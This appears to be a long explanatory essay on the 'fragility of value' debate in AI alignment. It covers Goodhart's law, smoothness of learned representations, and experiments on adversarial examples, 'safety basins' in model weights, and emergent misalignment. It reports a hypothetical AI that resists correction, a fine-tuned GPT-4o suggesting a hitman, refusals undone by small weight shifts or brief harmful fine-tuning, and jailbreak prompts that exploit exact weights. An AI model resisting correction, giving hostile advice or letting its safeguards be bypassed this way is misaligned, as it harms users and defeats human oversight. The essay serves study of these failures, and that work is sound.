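# Two ways a nearly right objective can fail: value that jumps in a learned representation, and a proxy pushed to extremes

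## What it means to say that human value is fragile

The fragility of value is the claim that a small error in the values a powerful agent pursues leads to a large loss of what people care about. It is one of the older arguments in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, and much of the pessimism in that field depends on it. Getting human values nearly right may be good enough if the claim is false, but if it is true, doing so may be almost no better than getting them badly wrong.

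Researchers have argued about the claim that human value is fragile since the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made it in 2009, partly because "fragile" covers two different failures. In the first, people may value two states of the world very differently even though an AI system represents them almost identically. In the second, a system may optimize a mostly correct proxy for human values so hard that it reaches states where the proxy no longer matches those values.

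The *human value function*, V, gives each state of the world a number for how good it is for people. Nobody has written this function down, but the arguments assume that it exists. A *proxy*, U, is the objective that a system optimises, and it agrees with V only in part. An *optimiser* is any process that steers towards states with high scores on some objective, and a *hard maximiser* is a system that always picks the option with the highest proxy score.

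### Yudkowsky's claim and Grace's doubt

In *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. His main example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values, but without the human dislike of repetition, might find the best single experience that its remaining values allow and replay it until the end of time.

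Yudkowsky argued that a mind can be intelligent without ever getting bored. An agent that maximises the expected score of its goal has to try new things only until it has a good enough idea of what scores best. After that, trying new things lowers its expected score. On his account, the human taste for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of how we evolved, and other kinds of mind need not share it.

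Yudkowsky gave two more examples of such omissions. A mind could pursue all the right feelings without caring whether anything outside it matched them, and so feel that it had helped a friend when there was no friend. Or a mind could make real discoveries with nobody conscious there to enjoy them, though he did not know whether such a mind is possible. He thought more than one omission is fatal by itself, though not all are ("Not every single blow will shatter all value").

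It takes a further argument to show that a future nobody optimised for human values would be almost worthless. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, later suggested the simplest one. Making the universe even decent by human standards takes resources, and most goals are better served by using those resources for something else.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the prospects of AI, wrote in 2019 that she was not yet convinced that human value is fragile, partly because she doubted the error would be as large as the examples suggest. In those examples, one person tries to write down human values through reflection alone and forgets something enormous. Grace compared this with describing a face in words and forgetting the nostrils. A modern machine-learning system that has seen many faces also produces an imperfect face, but usually one that looks far more like a face, and she expected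 the same of a system that learned human flourishing from examples. She thought even the written description might come out quite close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

She also doubted that a small error would destroy all value. She thought the evidence for that came from a few imagined cases in which a whole component of value was missing, and from an assumption that the AI takes over the world quickly and keeps its values forever. If it does not, she argued, the outcome depends on how fast people can correct it compared with how fast its influence grows. In her view, a somewhat misaligned future might still look to us like a utopia, only slightly worse than the best one people could have designed with thousands of years to think about it.

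Yudkowsky and Grace had different kinds of error in mind. Suppose, for illustration, that V multiplies three components of a good future, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that falls 5 per cent short on every component scores 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86, which is Grace's slightly disappointing utopia. A future with a perfect score on two components and zero on the third scores 0 overall. Both errors can seem small, the second because only one item is missing from a long list. We therefore can't say whether small errors are disastrous until we specify how to measure the size of an error.

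### What counts as a small error

In reply to Grace, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that the slogan "any distance from the truth loses everything" oversimplifies the fragility argument, because distance has no meaning until somebody chooses a way to measure it. For example, two instructions that differ only by the word "not" are close when measured by the letters they share, but opposite in meaning. Both measurements are correct, so whether the instructions are "close" depends on which one is used.

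How close two states of the world are also depends on the measure. A trained AI system has a *learned representation* (also called its concept space), an internal code that usually describes each state as a long list of numbers. Two states are close for the system when their lists are close. People have their own sense of which situations resemble each other. Wentworth granted that value may not be very fragile by this human measure, because situations that seem similar to us are usually about equally good. But he denied that this could hold in every representation, and said that value certainly is fragile under many of the simple distance rules a mathematician might write down. Nobody knows how to formalise the human measure, so we can't simply build it into an AI system.

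Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at learning distances, which is why it copes with vision and speech where simple rules break. Wentworth replied that networks learn distances useful for prediction, but safety requires that states the network treats as similar also seem similar to people. Part of their disagreement was that Shah was forecasting what networks would probably learn, while Wentworth wanted a way to check that they had learned it. The forecast could be right without providing that check, so neither position refutes the other.

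### Jumps in value and hard maximisers

A short comment in the same 2019 discussion, most likely Turner's, distinguished two things that everyone had been calling fragility. The first, Wentworth's subject, is the fragility of human value in concept space. The second is the fragility that results when a hard maximiser pushes its proxy as far as it can. The comment gave an example of each occurring without the other.

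In the first case, V jumps, so a small nudge in concept space takes the system from a good state to a terrible one. The results might still be acceptable in practice if people work out mild optimisation, a design that pursues a goal without pushing its score as high as possible. In the second case, V and the proxy are both fairly robust, but the AI maximises the proxy very hard, and implementation errors may still cause bad outcomes. The comment's example was an AI that tries to accumulate human value for itself, and resists correction, when its makers wanted it to help people obtain that value.

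About a year later Turner reviewed the whole exchange and called most of it confused, because people were arguing about whether "value is fragile" as though that were a single yes-or-no question. He treated fragility as a measure of how much the goodness of the final outcome changes when something is perturbed, given a starting state and a process that acts on it. Anyone using this measure has to specify what is perturbed and what process then runs. For example, one could disturb a system's training while it learns a representation of human values, or alter the finished objective of a maximiser. The process matters too, because a hard maximiser and a mild optimiser can start from the same flawed representation and produce very different outcomes.

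| | A mild optimiser acts | A hard maximiser acts |
|---|---|---|
| **V changes gradually across the representation** | Small errors in the objective should cost little | Harm is still possible, through faulty implementation or by driving the proxy to states where it no longer tracks V |
| **V jumps between neighbouring points** | A small error can cross a jump, but the outcome may stay acceptable | The system searches hard and may land on the wrong side of a jump |

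The 2019 comment supplies the top right and bottom left cells; the other two are what one would expect from combining its parts.

Turner thought this explained why people kept misunderstanding each other. Someone who pictures a single maximiser quickly rising to power will call value fragile, while someone who pictures a slower world of many AI services, each kept in line by roughly sensible incentives, will not. They may agree completely about distance and still disagree about fragility, because they have different processes in mind. Turner also pointed out that Yudkowsky's thesis is about what has to steer the future for it to be good, whether that is an AI, a society or anything else. The thesis does not itself predict that somebody will write values down, hand them to a maximiser and run it, so concluding from it that alignment is hard takes further argument.

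Wentworth objected to making the process part of the definition. He said the idea of fragility is useful because one can study it once and reuse the answer across many scenarios, which a distance rule allows. The distance that matters then depends on the scenario. If one AI rises quickly, outcomes are close when that AI's own concepts make them similar. If many firms run the world through AI, closeness means similar economic results, such as similar profits.

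The two of them ended up near a common formulation. Let W be the set of world-states that the situation allows, and let the system choose the state in W with the highest U. Is that state also close to the best in W by the measure of V? The perturbation is the difference between U and V, and the process decides which states belong to W. (A mild optimiser changes the rule of choice as well, since it does not always take the top-scoring state.)

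Wentworth added a toy model of what an answer could look like. Near the best state, a smooth V falls away roughly as the square of the distance moved, but at different rates in different directions:

loss of value ≈ ½ (k₁d₁² + k₂d₂² + …)

where each d is the distance moved in one direction and each k measures how sharply V curves there. Suppose there are only two directions, with k₁ = 200 and k₂ = 0.02. An error in U that shifts the chosen state by one unit in the first direction costs 100 units of value, while the same shift in the second costs 0.01. If the situation permits movement only in the flat direction, value is robust, and if it permits movement in the steep one, value is fragile. Wentworth warned that the model has a long list of problems. One limit is plain from the formula, which assumes that V is smooth and so cannot describe a jump.

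Later writers have often included the optimisation process in the definition. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. He then asks how extreme the optimisation must be. Even a mild pursuit of paperclips yields little that people want, but paperclips are far from human values to begin with. If an AI has a slightly odd notion of helpfulness or honesty, the results of pursuing it mildly could well correlate with real helpfulness or honesty, and it seems to take strong optimisation to break that correlation. He considers it an open question how strong the optimisation would have to be.

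### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This kind of breakdown is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The term now covers almost any case in which pursuing a measure makes it a worse guide to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted these cases into four types in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their basic set-up, an actor cannot see V and so accepts only states whose proxy score U reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold means selecting harder.

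*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If U equals V plus a random error, selecting for a high U selects for a high error as well as a high V. *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, illustrates this with basketball. Height helps, but the best player of the time was 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. If V and the error follow independent bell curves of equal width centred on zero, an option with a proxy score of 4 has an average true value of 2, half its score. In this simple case, a higher score still means a better option on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

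*Extremal* Goodhart arises because the states in which a proxy takes extreme values may differ in kind from the ordinary states in which people observed it to work. Height helps at basketball, for example, but it stops helping long before 8 feet 11 inches, the height of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this failure can happen. A model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight over the observed range, or the relation itself may change past some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can withstand and the gauge begins to read low.

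In *causal* Goodhart, the actor's own intervention changes the relation between proxy and goal. A planner with an accurate model of where the wind blows hardest may still fail by building so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them to collect it.

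Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection on a proxy, so a hard maximiser can run into both without an adversary or any change in how the world works. Extremal Goodhart is more worrying for anyone with a nearly right objective, because close agreement between U and V in ordinary states is little evidence that they agree in the states the maximiser will choose. A jump in V, by contrast, is a property of V and the representation that exists even without an optimiser, and a random error can cross it as well as a deliberate search.

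## How a small shift in a representation can change value sharply

Every learning system has to treat some situations as alike, because the world has too many states to learn about one at a time. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, describe the usual principle that similar states should get similar predictions. What a system learns about one state then carries over to similar ones, which is also how it can come to confuse two states that people value very differently.

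An encoder, usually part of a neural network, turns each state x into a code φ(x), a list of numbers that represents it. The system measures how alike two states are by the distance between their codes. If the distance is small, it gives the states about the same score and chooses between them on minor grounds such as cost. But people may find one of the states acceptable and the other appalling.

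Suppose two patients have recovered from the same operation, but one agreed to it and the other refused. Their test results, length of stay and bills all match. An encoder trained to predict recovery may give the two cases almost the same code. That suits its training objective, since consent has little bearing on how wounds heal.

Small differences can also add up. *distance functions are hard*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes how a small group tried in 2018 to define when two mathematical proofs rest on the same ideas. They began by counting proofs as similar if a small edit turns one into the other. But suppose someone has a long proof A and then discovers a completely different one-line proof B. They could add B to the end of A, then delete A a little at a time. Each step is a small edit and can leave a valid proof, but the final proof contains nothing of A. An AI system that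 kept replacing its current plan with a similar one could drift in the same way.

### The smoothness condition

Treating near states as interchangeable is safe if V changes slowly as the code changes. Mathematicians express this with the *Lipschitz condition*:

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L × d(φ(x), φ(y)) for every pair of states x and y

Here d is the distance between two codes, and L is a fixed upper limit on how much V can change per unit of distance. If L is 2 and two codes are 0.01 apart, the states differ in value by at most 0.02. If L is 1,000, the limit on that difference is 10, so the condition rules nothing out when values range from 0 to 1.

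No L satisfies the condition when two states of different value share a code. The distance between them is zero, so the right-hand side is zero whatever L is, while the left-hand side is positive. Le Lan and colleagues prove that if every state is at distance zero from every other, only constant functions are continuous. V could then meet the condition only if people valued all states equally.

At the opposite extreme, every state is at distance 1 from every other. Any function with a limited range then satisfies the condition for some L, as Le Lan and colleagues also show, but the system can't use what it learned about one state to judge another. A distance rule that is useful for learning lies between these extremes, so it must put some different states close together.

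The harm from merging two states under one code depends on how much their values differ. Suppose a system gives two states the same code only if their values differ by at most 0.01. V can still be discontinuous, because two states at distance zero may have slightly different values, but confusing them loses at most 0.01 in value.

The condition is harder to meet if V includes what a state leads to as well as what is good about it now. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, the value of a state usually means the total reward expected from it onwards, with each later step multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) contains a proof that this total is smooth if the rewards, the way the world responds to actions and the system's own rule for acting are all smooth enough.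 The argument gives

L = R / (1 − γK), provided that γK is below 1

where R measures how fast the immediate reward changes with distance, and K is the most by which one step can stretch the gap between two states. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, L is 10 if gaps keep their size (K = 1). If each step can stretch them by a tenth (K = 1.1), L is 100. At K = 1.2 the proof no longer gives any guarantee, though V may still happen to be smooth. Two states can therefore be almost identical today and still differ a great deal in value, because the small difference between them grows.

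### A worked example: consent

The medical case shows how the choice of distance enters. Suppose that a code consists of n yes-or-no features, each either 0 or 1, and that two outcomes match on all of them except whether the patient consented. People value the outcome with consent at 0.9 and the outcome without it at 0.1. A common measure of distance is the root-mean-square difference, which squares the difference on each feature, averages the squares and takes the square root. Only one feature differs here, so

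d = √(1/n)

With 100 features, the two outcomes are 0.1 apart. Their values differ by 0.8, so L must be at least 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. With 10,000 features, they are 0.01 apart and L must be at least 80. Describing the outcomes in more detail brings them closer together because the one feature that matters is now averaged with 9,999 that match.

The size of L depends partly on the units, since doubling every distance would halve L without changing the system. Comparing the consent gap with other gaps in the same code is more informative. For example, two outcomes that both involve consent but differ on 25 trivial features out of 100, such as the ward and the time of day, are √(25/100) = 0.5 apart. That is five times the distance between the pair that differs on consent, although people may value these two outcomes equally. A system that treated everything within 0.2 as interchangeable would merge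 the pair that differs on consent, while still distinguishing the pair that differs only on trivial features.

The problem goes away if the distance gives consent half of the total weight in the average and the other features share the rest. The outcomes with and without consent are then √0.5, or about 0.71, apart however many features there are, and an L of about 1.13 is enough for that pair. With 100 features, the 25 trivial differences produce a distance of about 0.36, so they now count as a smaller change than the loss of consent.

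But somebody has to know that consent deserves half the weight. *distance functions are hard* argues more generally that the distance people want in such cases probably depends on values already, so defining it is likely to be as hard as the alignment problem it was meant to simplify. One could define the distance between two states as the difference in their value, and V would then satisfy the condition with L = 1. Le Lan and colleagues prove a result of this kind for distances built from value functions. However, nobody can compute such a distance for human values without already having V.

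Researchers have also defined distance by consequences. Under a *bisimulation metric*, two states are close if the same actions bring similar rewards in both and lead to states that are also close. *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (2021) restates an earlier result that the value of acting optimally is smooth under this distance, with L = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The metric requires a reward but no list of important features. If the reward leaves out consent, and consent has no effect on any later reward, the two medical outcomes are at distance zero. The theorem still holds, but it then applies to the optimal value under that reward, which is no longer V.

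### Jumps, steep slopes and changes of choice

Writers on fragility use "discontinuity" for three different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In a *true jump*, V changes by a fixed amount however close together the codes are. This happens when two states of different value share a code, and it can also happen at a threshold. For example, if a code records the exact time at which a patient consented, consent given a second before the first incision and consent given a second after it have codes that are close together. Most people would value them very differently, and the difference in value would be the same if the gap were only a millisecond.

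In a *steep slope*, V changes quickly but continuously. Strictly speaking, the consent example with n features is of this kind, since some finite L works for each n. In Wentworth's toy model of slopes near the best state, the loss is about k/2 times the square of the shift, where k is the curvature. A shift of 0.1 reduces value by 0.005 when k is 1, but by 1.0 when k is 200, which is the full range of a scale from 0 to 1.

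On a slope, better measurement can greatly reduce the loss. With a curvature of 200, halving the shift to 0.05 cuts the loss from 1.0 to 0.25, and a shift of 0.01 reduces it to 0.01. At a jump, smaller errors make the system less likely to end up on the wrong side, but the loss is just as large when it does. A system whose codes are accurate only to within 0.1 can't distinguish a steep enough slope from a jump, so anyone relying on it would have to treat both as jumps.

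The third kind is a *change of choice*, in which the system suddenly picks a different state even though V and the codes stay the same. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards determine the behaviour of language models, traces such jumps to cases where several options are equally or almost equally good. Suppose two options have proxy scores of 0.50 and 0.49. A hard maximiser always picks the first, but if a small error lowers that option's score by 0.02, it always picks the second.

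Adding some randomness smooths this out. *The Policy Cliff* describes an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards a system for spreading its choices across the options. Each option's probability is then proportional to exp(score/α), where a larger α means more spreading. With α at 0.1, the error in the example changes the first option's probability from about 52 per cent to about 48 per cent. With α at 0.001, the probability drops from almost 100 per cent to almost 0, much as it does for a system that always picks the highest score. The bonus smooths only the system's choices, not how much people value the results. If people would hate the second option, a system with α at 0.1 picks it nearly half the time even before the error.

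An agent's choice can change even when its representation is not misleading. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each train can go straight or turn, and they crash if both turn.

| State of the junction | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
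| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees exactly with people about three of the four states, and all four states have different codes. But a hard maximiser with these values causes the crash. If the agent's value for the crash rises slowly from 0, the outcome stays perfect until that value passes 0.9, when the human value of the outcome drops from 0.9 to 0.

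That last small step does so much harm only because the agent was already badly wrong about the crash. When two options nearly tie on the proxy, switching between them does little harm if the proxy's error is small in every state the system can choose, because the options are then nearly equal in V too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this is a much stronger requirement than being accurate on tested examples.

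### Small changes to the objective

The question about distance applies to objectives as well as states. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of an accurate description of human values. This changes the description by roughly one bit, but a system that optimises the result will produce the worst possible outcome. In the railway example, the human values would become −0.9, −0.7, −0.4 and 0, which reverses their order and gives the crash the highest score.

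The sign flip is a small change only when measured in bits. State by state, the two objectives differ by 1.8, 1.4, 0.8 and 0, an average of 1.0, which is larger than the whole range of human values in the example. The sign flip therefore does not show that an objective which scores nearly every state correctly is likely to be reversed.

The note contrasts this with a case where small changes have small effects. Suppose the loss from falling short of what people want is *convex*, shaped like a bowl with the best state at the bottom. A small error in the parameters then moves the bottom only a little. If people want a room at 20 degrees and the loss is the square of the distance from 20, a system that aims for 20.5 loses only 0.25. Grace seems to have had something like this gentle version of the curvature model in mind when she imagined a slightly disappointing utopia.

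The note places real human values somewhere between these cases. It states the belief that, of the nearly accurate versions of human values an AI system might end up with, a non-trivial fraction would lead to catastrophe under a plausible amount of optimisation, and another non-trivial fraction to a good outcome. This is a hypothesis for mathematicians to work on, and the note does not estimate either fraction.

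### Why values may be harder to encode than trees

Whether real codes place consent far from its absence depends on what the network learned. Shah thought machine learning was good at finding distances, and he saw no reason why a system that can predict motion and missing pixels could not become good at predicting what people value. He expected vision models to have roughly the same concept of a tree as people do, apart from details such as Christmas trees, if they were trained on richer data. That data would include many more images, touch, perhaps sound, and the chance to act on the world and see what happens. Faint changes to a picture can fool image classifiers, and he blamed these strange errors on training data too poor to teach human concepts.

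Wentworth agreed about trees but did not expect the success to carry over to values, and gave three reasons that he thought all expressed the same idea. One is that things in images correspond to clusters in the physical world. Trees resemble one another in ways that help predict what they will look like or do next, so the concept is useful for a network trained on prediction. Values and agency seemed different to him, because one could in principle predict the world perfectly well without describing any part of it as an agent that wants things.

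His second reason was that values depend partly on situations that will never occur. Someone's view of consent includes what they would think of operations that no surgeon will ever perform, and a record of actual events contains no examples of those. Finally, people disagree about values, and even about what values are, while they generally agree on what a tree is. If two people would place the same pair of outcomes at different distances, more data will not give the network a single human distance to learn.

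The argument from prediction looks weaker for a system that learns from human writing. People write very differently about an operation the patient refused and one the patient agreed to, so representing the difference helps a network predict their words. A commenter on *distance functions are hard* argued that a system trained on enough human data would acquire many of the concepts needed to predict human values. Another replied that how well advanced systems will mirror human concepts by default is very much an open question, since concepts that look similar may differ in ways that are hard to notice.

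Even if that commenter is right about what a network learns, a code can contain a feature without giving it much weight. In the worked example, the code with 10,000 features records consent perfectly, so another program could read it without error, yet the two outcomes are only 0.01 apart. Success at predicting human judgements would show that the code contains the information, but whether the system treats the two outcomes as different depends on which distance it uses when it acts.

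Learned distances work well on some tasks. In another comment on the same post, a reader cited face recognition, where engineers have trained successful systems by learning a distance between pictures of faces, and suggested that the real lesson was that hand-written rules are brittle. The post's author agreed that learning a distance is practical for some problems, and narrowed the claim to distances that somebody has to specify in full. Engineers can correct a distance between faces wherever it is wrong because they can check whether two pictures show the same person, but they have no such check for values.

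Shah did not claim that richer data would teach a network what people value. He said he did not know what such a dataset would look like, partly because it is unclear exactly what people value. He preferred AI systems that try to help, as a personal assistant can without knowing everything an employer cares about, and did not want systems to guess human values and optimise the guess. Wentworth doubted that this avoids the problem, since a helpful system still needs a concept of what somebody wants, and he thought that concept was as different from the concept of a tree as values are. He expected that if anyone found a way to check whether a network's concepts match ours for images, it would work for values too.

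## What trained networks show about learned concepts

Shah and Wentworth disagreed about which concepts networks would learn, and experiments can now test part of that disagreement. Researchers slightly disturb a trained network and record how much its behaviour changes. They can disturb its *input*, the picture or text it receives; its *activations*, the numbers it computes from that input on the way to an answer, including the code φ(x); or its *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds to every input. A network may tolerate small changes to its weights and still misclassify a slightly altered picture, so results about one do not carry over to the other.

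### Small changes to the input

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would hardly notice the change. Such small changes can work partly because a picture contains so many numbers. Suppose a cat detector multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour picture (224 × 224 pixels, three colour values each) by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results. Changing every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score increases it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, even though the root-mean-square difference between the two pictures is only 0.01.

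If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.04. That is almost 400 times less than the deliberate change moves it, even though both changes are the same size. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they also take inputs made up of very many numbers. Mind (2017), in a comment on the website Arbital, named inputs that large as one requirement for adversarial examples to work.

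A commenter in the 2019 discussion said that adversarial examples prove human and machine concepts sometimes differ dramatically, but that perhaps only an adversary who searches for such cases is likely to find them. If so, a system in ordinary use would rarely encounter one.

Hard maximisation differs from ordinary use because it also involves search. The commenter compared it to extremal Goodhart, since the search is for the highest score and nobody is trying to fool the system. Mind pointed out that even picking the best of many data points is a search through possible inputs, though a cruder one than the search that usually produces adversarial examples.

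As a test, the commenter proposed finding the picture that most strongly activates a network's cat detector and checking whether it looks like a cat to people. If it does, then by analogy the future that ranks highest under a learned concept of the good might also be good by human standards.

*Feature visualisation* comes close to this test. Researchers choose a part of the network and repeatedly adjust a picture's pixels to make that part respond more strongly. The commenter soon found a published account of the technique, and its results were discouraging. Simple optimisation produces a picture full of noise and meaningless fine patterns, yet the network responds strongly to it. Adding constraints that favour natural-looking images makes the pictures more recognisable, but some of the likeness then comes from the constraints rather than the network's concept.

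This counts against the hopeful answer, at least for a search that can use any pattern of pixels. An agent in the world can choose only among the states its situation allows, so its more limited search might end at something that still looks like a cat.

Mismatches also occur in unaltered pictures. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) tested networks on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people handle better. Some networks improved by up to 9.5 percentage points after *fine-tuning*, a short round of further training, brought their codes closer to human similarity judgements. Because these photographs are difficult for networks, the results don't show how often an ordinary photograph causes such an error.

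### Whether networks group things as people do

Wentworth required that states a network treats as similar also seem similar to people. The main experiment by Muttenthaler and colleagues measures something close to this for pictures. They showed people three pictures at a time and asked which was the odd one out. A network's odd one out is the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar codes.

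The table shows how often networks, before any fine-tuning on human judgements, chose the same picture as most people, and how well people agreed with one another. Guessing would give 33 per cent agreement.

| What the three pictures test | Networks | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between broadly different categories | 36% to 57% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within one category | 46% to 63% | 66% |
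| The boundary between categories | 70% to 94% | 89% |

(A network can score higher than the human figure because it only has to match the majority, while individual people often differ from the majority.)

The networks did best at the boundaries between categories, which many of them had learned from labelled pictures. They did much worse on broad relations, where one standard image classifier did barely better than chance. It placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. A network can therefore classify images very well even if the distances in its representation are quite unlike human judgements of similarity.

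Shah expected richer data to bring networks' concepts closer to human ones. Some evidence bears on this but does not settle it. Networks trained on pictures meant to resemble what people see in life had severe difficulty matching human judgements. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models that handle both pictures and text, did about as well as the better vision networks or slightly better. The experiment did not test touch and interaction, which Shah also had in mind, and the models are no longer new.

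Fine-tuning on simulated human judgements raised agreement on broad relations to between 66 and 69 per cent. Networks can evidently represent something like the human arrangement, though their usual training did not produce it. The researchers could also check the result against people's judgements, which is the kind of check Wentworth wanted.

This check, however, measures how similar pictures look, not how good the things in them are. Photographs of an operation done with consent and one done without it might look almost the same to anyone, so a network that perfectly matched human judgements of similarity would still place them close together.

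### Small changes to the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how far one can move a language model's weights before it stops refusing harmful requests. They picked a random direction d, moved the weights θ along it, and recorded

S(θ + αd)

where S is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. They scaled d separately for each layer of the network, so that α = 0.1 moves a layer's weights by a tenth of that layer's overall size. They tried this on four open models, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. The test set was 80 harmful requests, and a program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain key phrases.

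All four models stayed as safe as before while the shift was small, but beyond some point their safety collapsed. Peng and colleagues compare this drop to a step and call the safe region around the original weights a *safety basin*. The models' general abilities, however, declined gradually as the shift grew.

A model's behaviour at its original weights is a poor guide to the size of its basin. On a larger set of 520 requests, the four unaltered models failed to refuse between 0.19 and 2.5 per cent, so all looked quite safe. But their basins differed in width and depth, and Llama 3 did best on a score that averages safety over many random shifts in the weights.

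The measurements don't show whether this is a jump or a steep slope. Peng and colleagues took 20 steps along each direction. If those steps run from α = −0.5 to α = 0.5, the range they use for their score, neighbouring measurements are about 0.05 apart, and any change within one step will look sudden. They also count each answer as either a refusal or not, which hides gradual changes in what the model writes, although they report that the basin appears with other measures and other sets of requests too.

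*AsFT* (2025), a later work on safer fine-tuning, formally defines the basin as all shifts along two random directions, within fixed limits, that keep S at or below a chosen threshold. A basin defined this way has an edge wherever S crosses the threshold, even if S rises gently there.

Random changes to the weights also do less damage than targeted ones, as was true of pixels. Earlier researchers had undermined the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 by fine-tuning them on only ten harmful examples. Peng and colleagues' explanation is that such training moves the weights out of the basin. When they mixed safe examples with the harmful ones, the weights stayed in the basin and the model kept refusing.

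Peng and colleagues also studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Changing the weights slightly at random made many of these prompts much less effective. The prompts seem to have exploited details of one exact set of weights, which fits the suggestion that an adversary finds cases that would not turn up by chance. But the researchers warn that an attacker could design prompts to work on several altered versions of the model at once.

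### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, when a user said she was fed up with her husband, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

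The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment varies by subject. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and then trained models on sets of 6,000 answers, some correct and some incorrect. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the answers were wrong for health advice and 75 per cent for code. They caution that smaller shares of bad data have altered models in other research. Training on only 120 examples of secure code reversed the effect, after which the model gave misaligned answers 0.1 per cent of the time, representing one ambiguous answer.

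The change to the weights can also be small, in the sense that few numbers are adjusted. Wang and colleagues recount that Edward Turner and others altered only a single weight matrix, using a *rank-1* change, which is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this leaves 10,000 numbers to adjust instead of 25 million. But adjusting so few numbers can still move the weights a long way. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of set-up as using a large scaling factor, which multiplies the effect of those numbers.

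Rao and colleagues also tested how suddenly the change happens, because Edward Turner's group had reported a sharp transition during training. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The small set of adjustable weights changed direction abruptly at around step 200 of the first phase, but this did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers or recur in the later phases.

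Just 40 safe examples at first seemed to correct the model and stop risky advice from affecting it. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

The usual way of scoring answers can make a gradual change look sudden. Another language model gives each answer an alignment score from 0 to 100, and researchers count a coherent answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. Suppose all the answers are coherent and each one's score falls from 35 to 25 during training. The average falls by only 10 points, but the share counted as misaligned rises from 0 to 100 per cent.

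Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual pattern when they compared misalignment with training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training examples. In most cases, misalignment grew roughly logarithmically as the loss fell. They also varied how fast the model learned at different stages of training, but found no version that learned the narrow task equally well with much less broad misalignment.

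Models differ greatly in how strongly they react. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and tested each result on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out items from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

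where r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. If deception rises from 50 to 75 per cent of answers, Δ is 0.5, because half of the possible increase has happened.

The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers unchanged, so the training may have barely affected it. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

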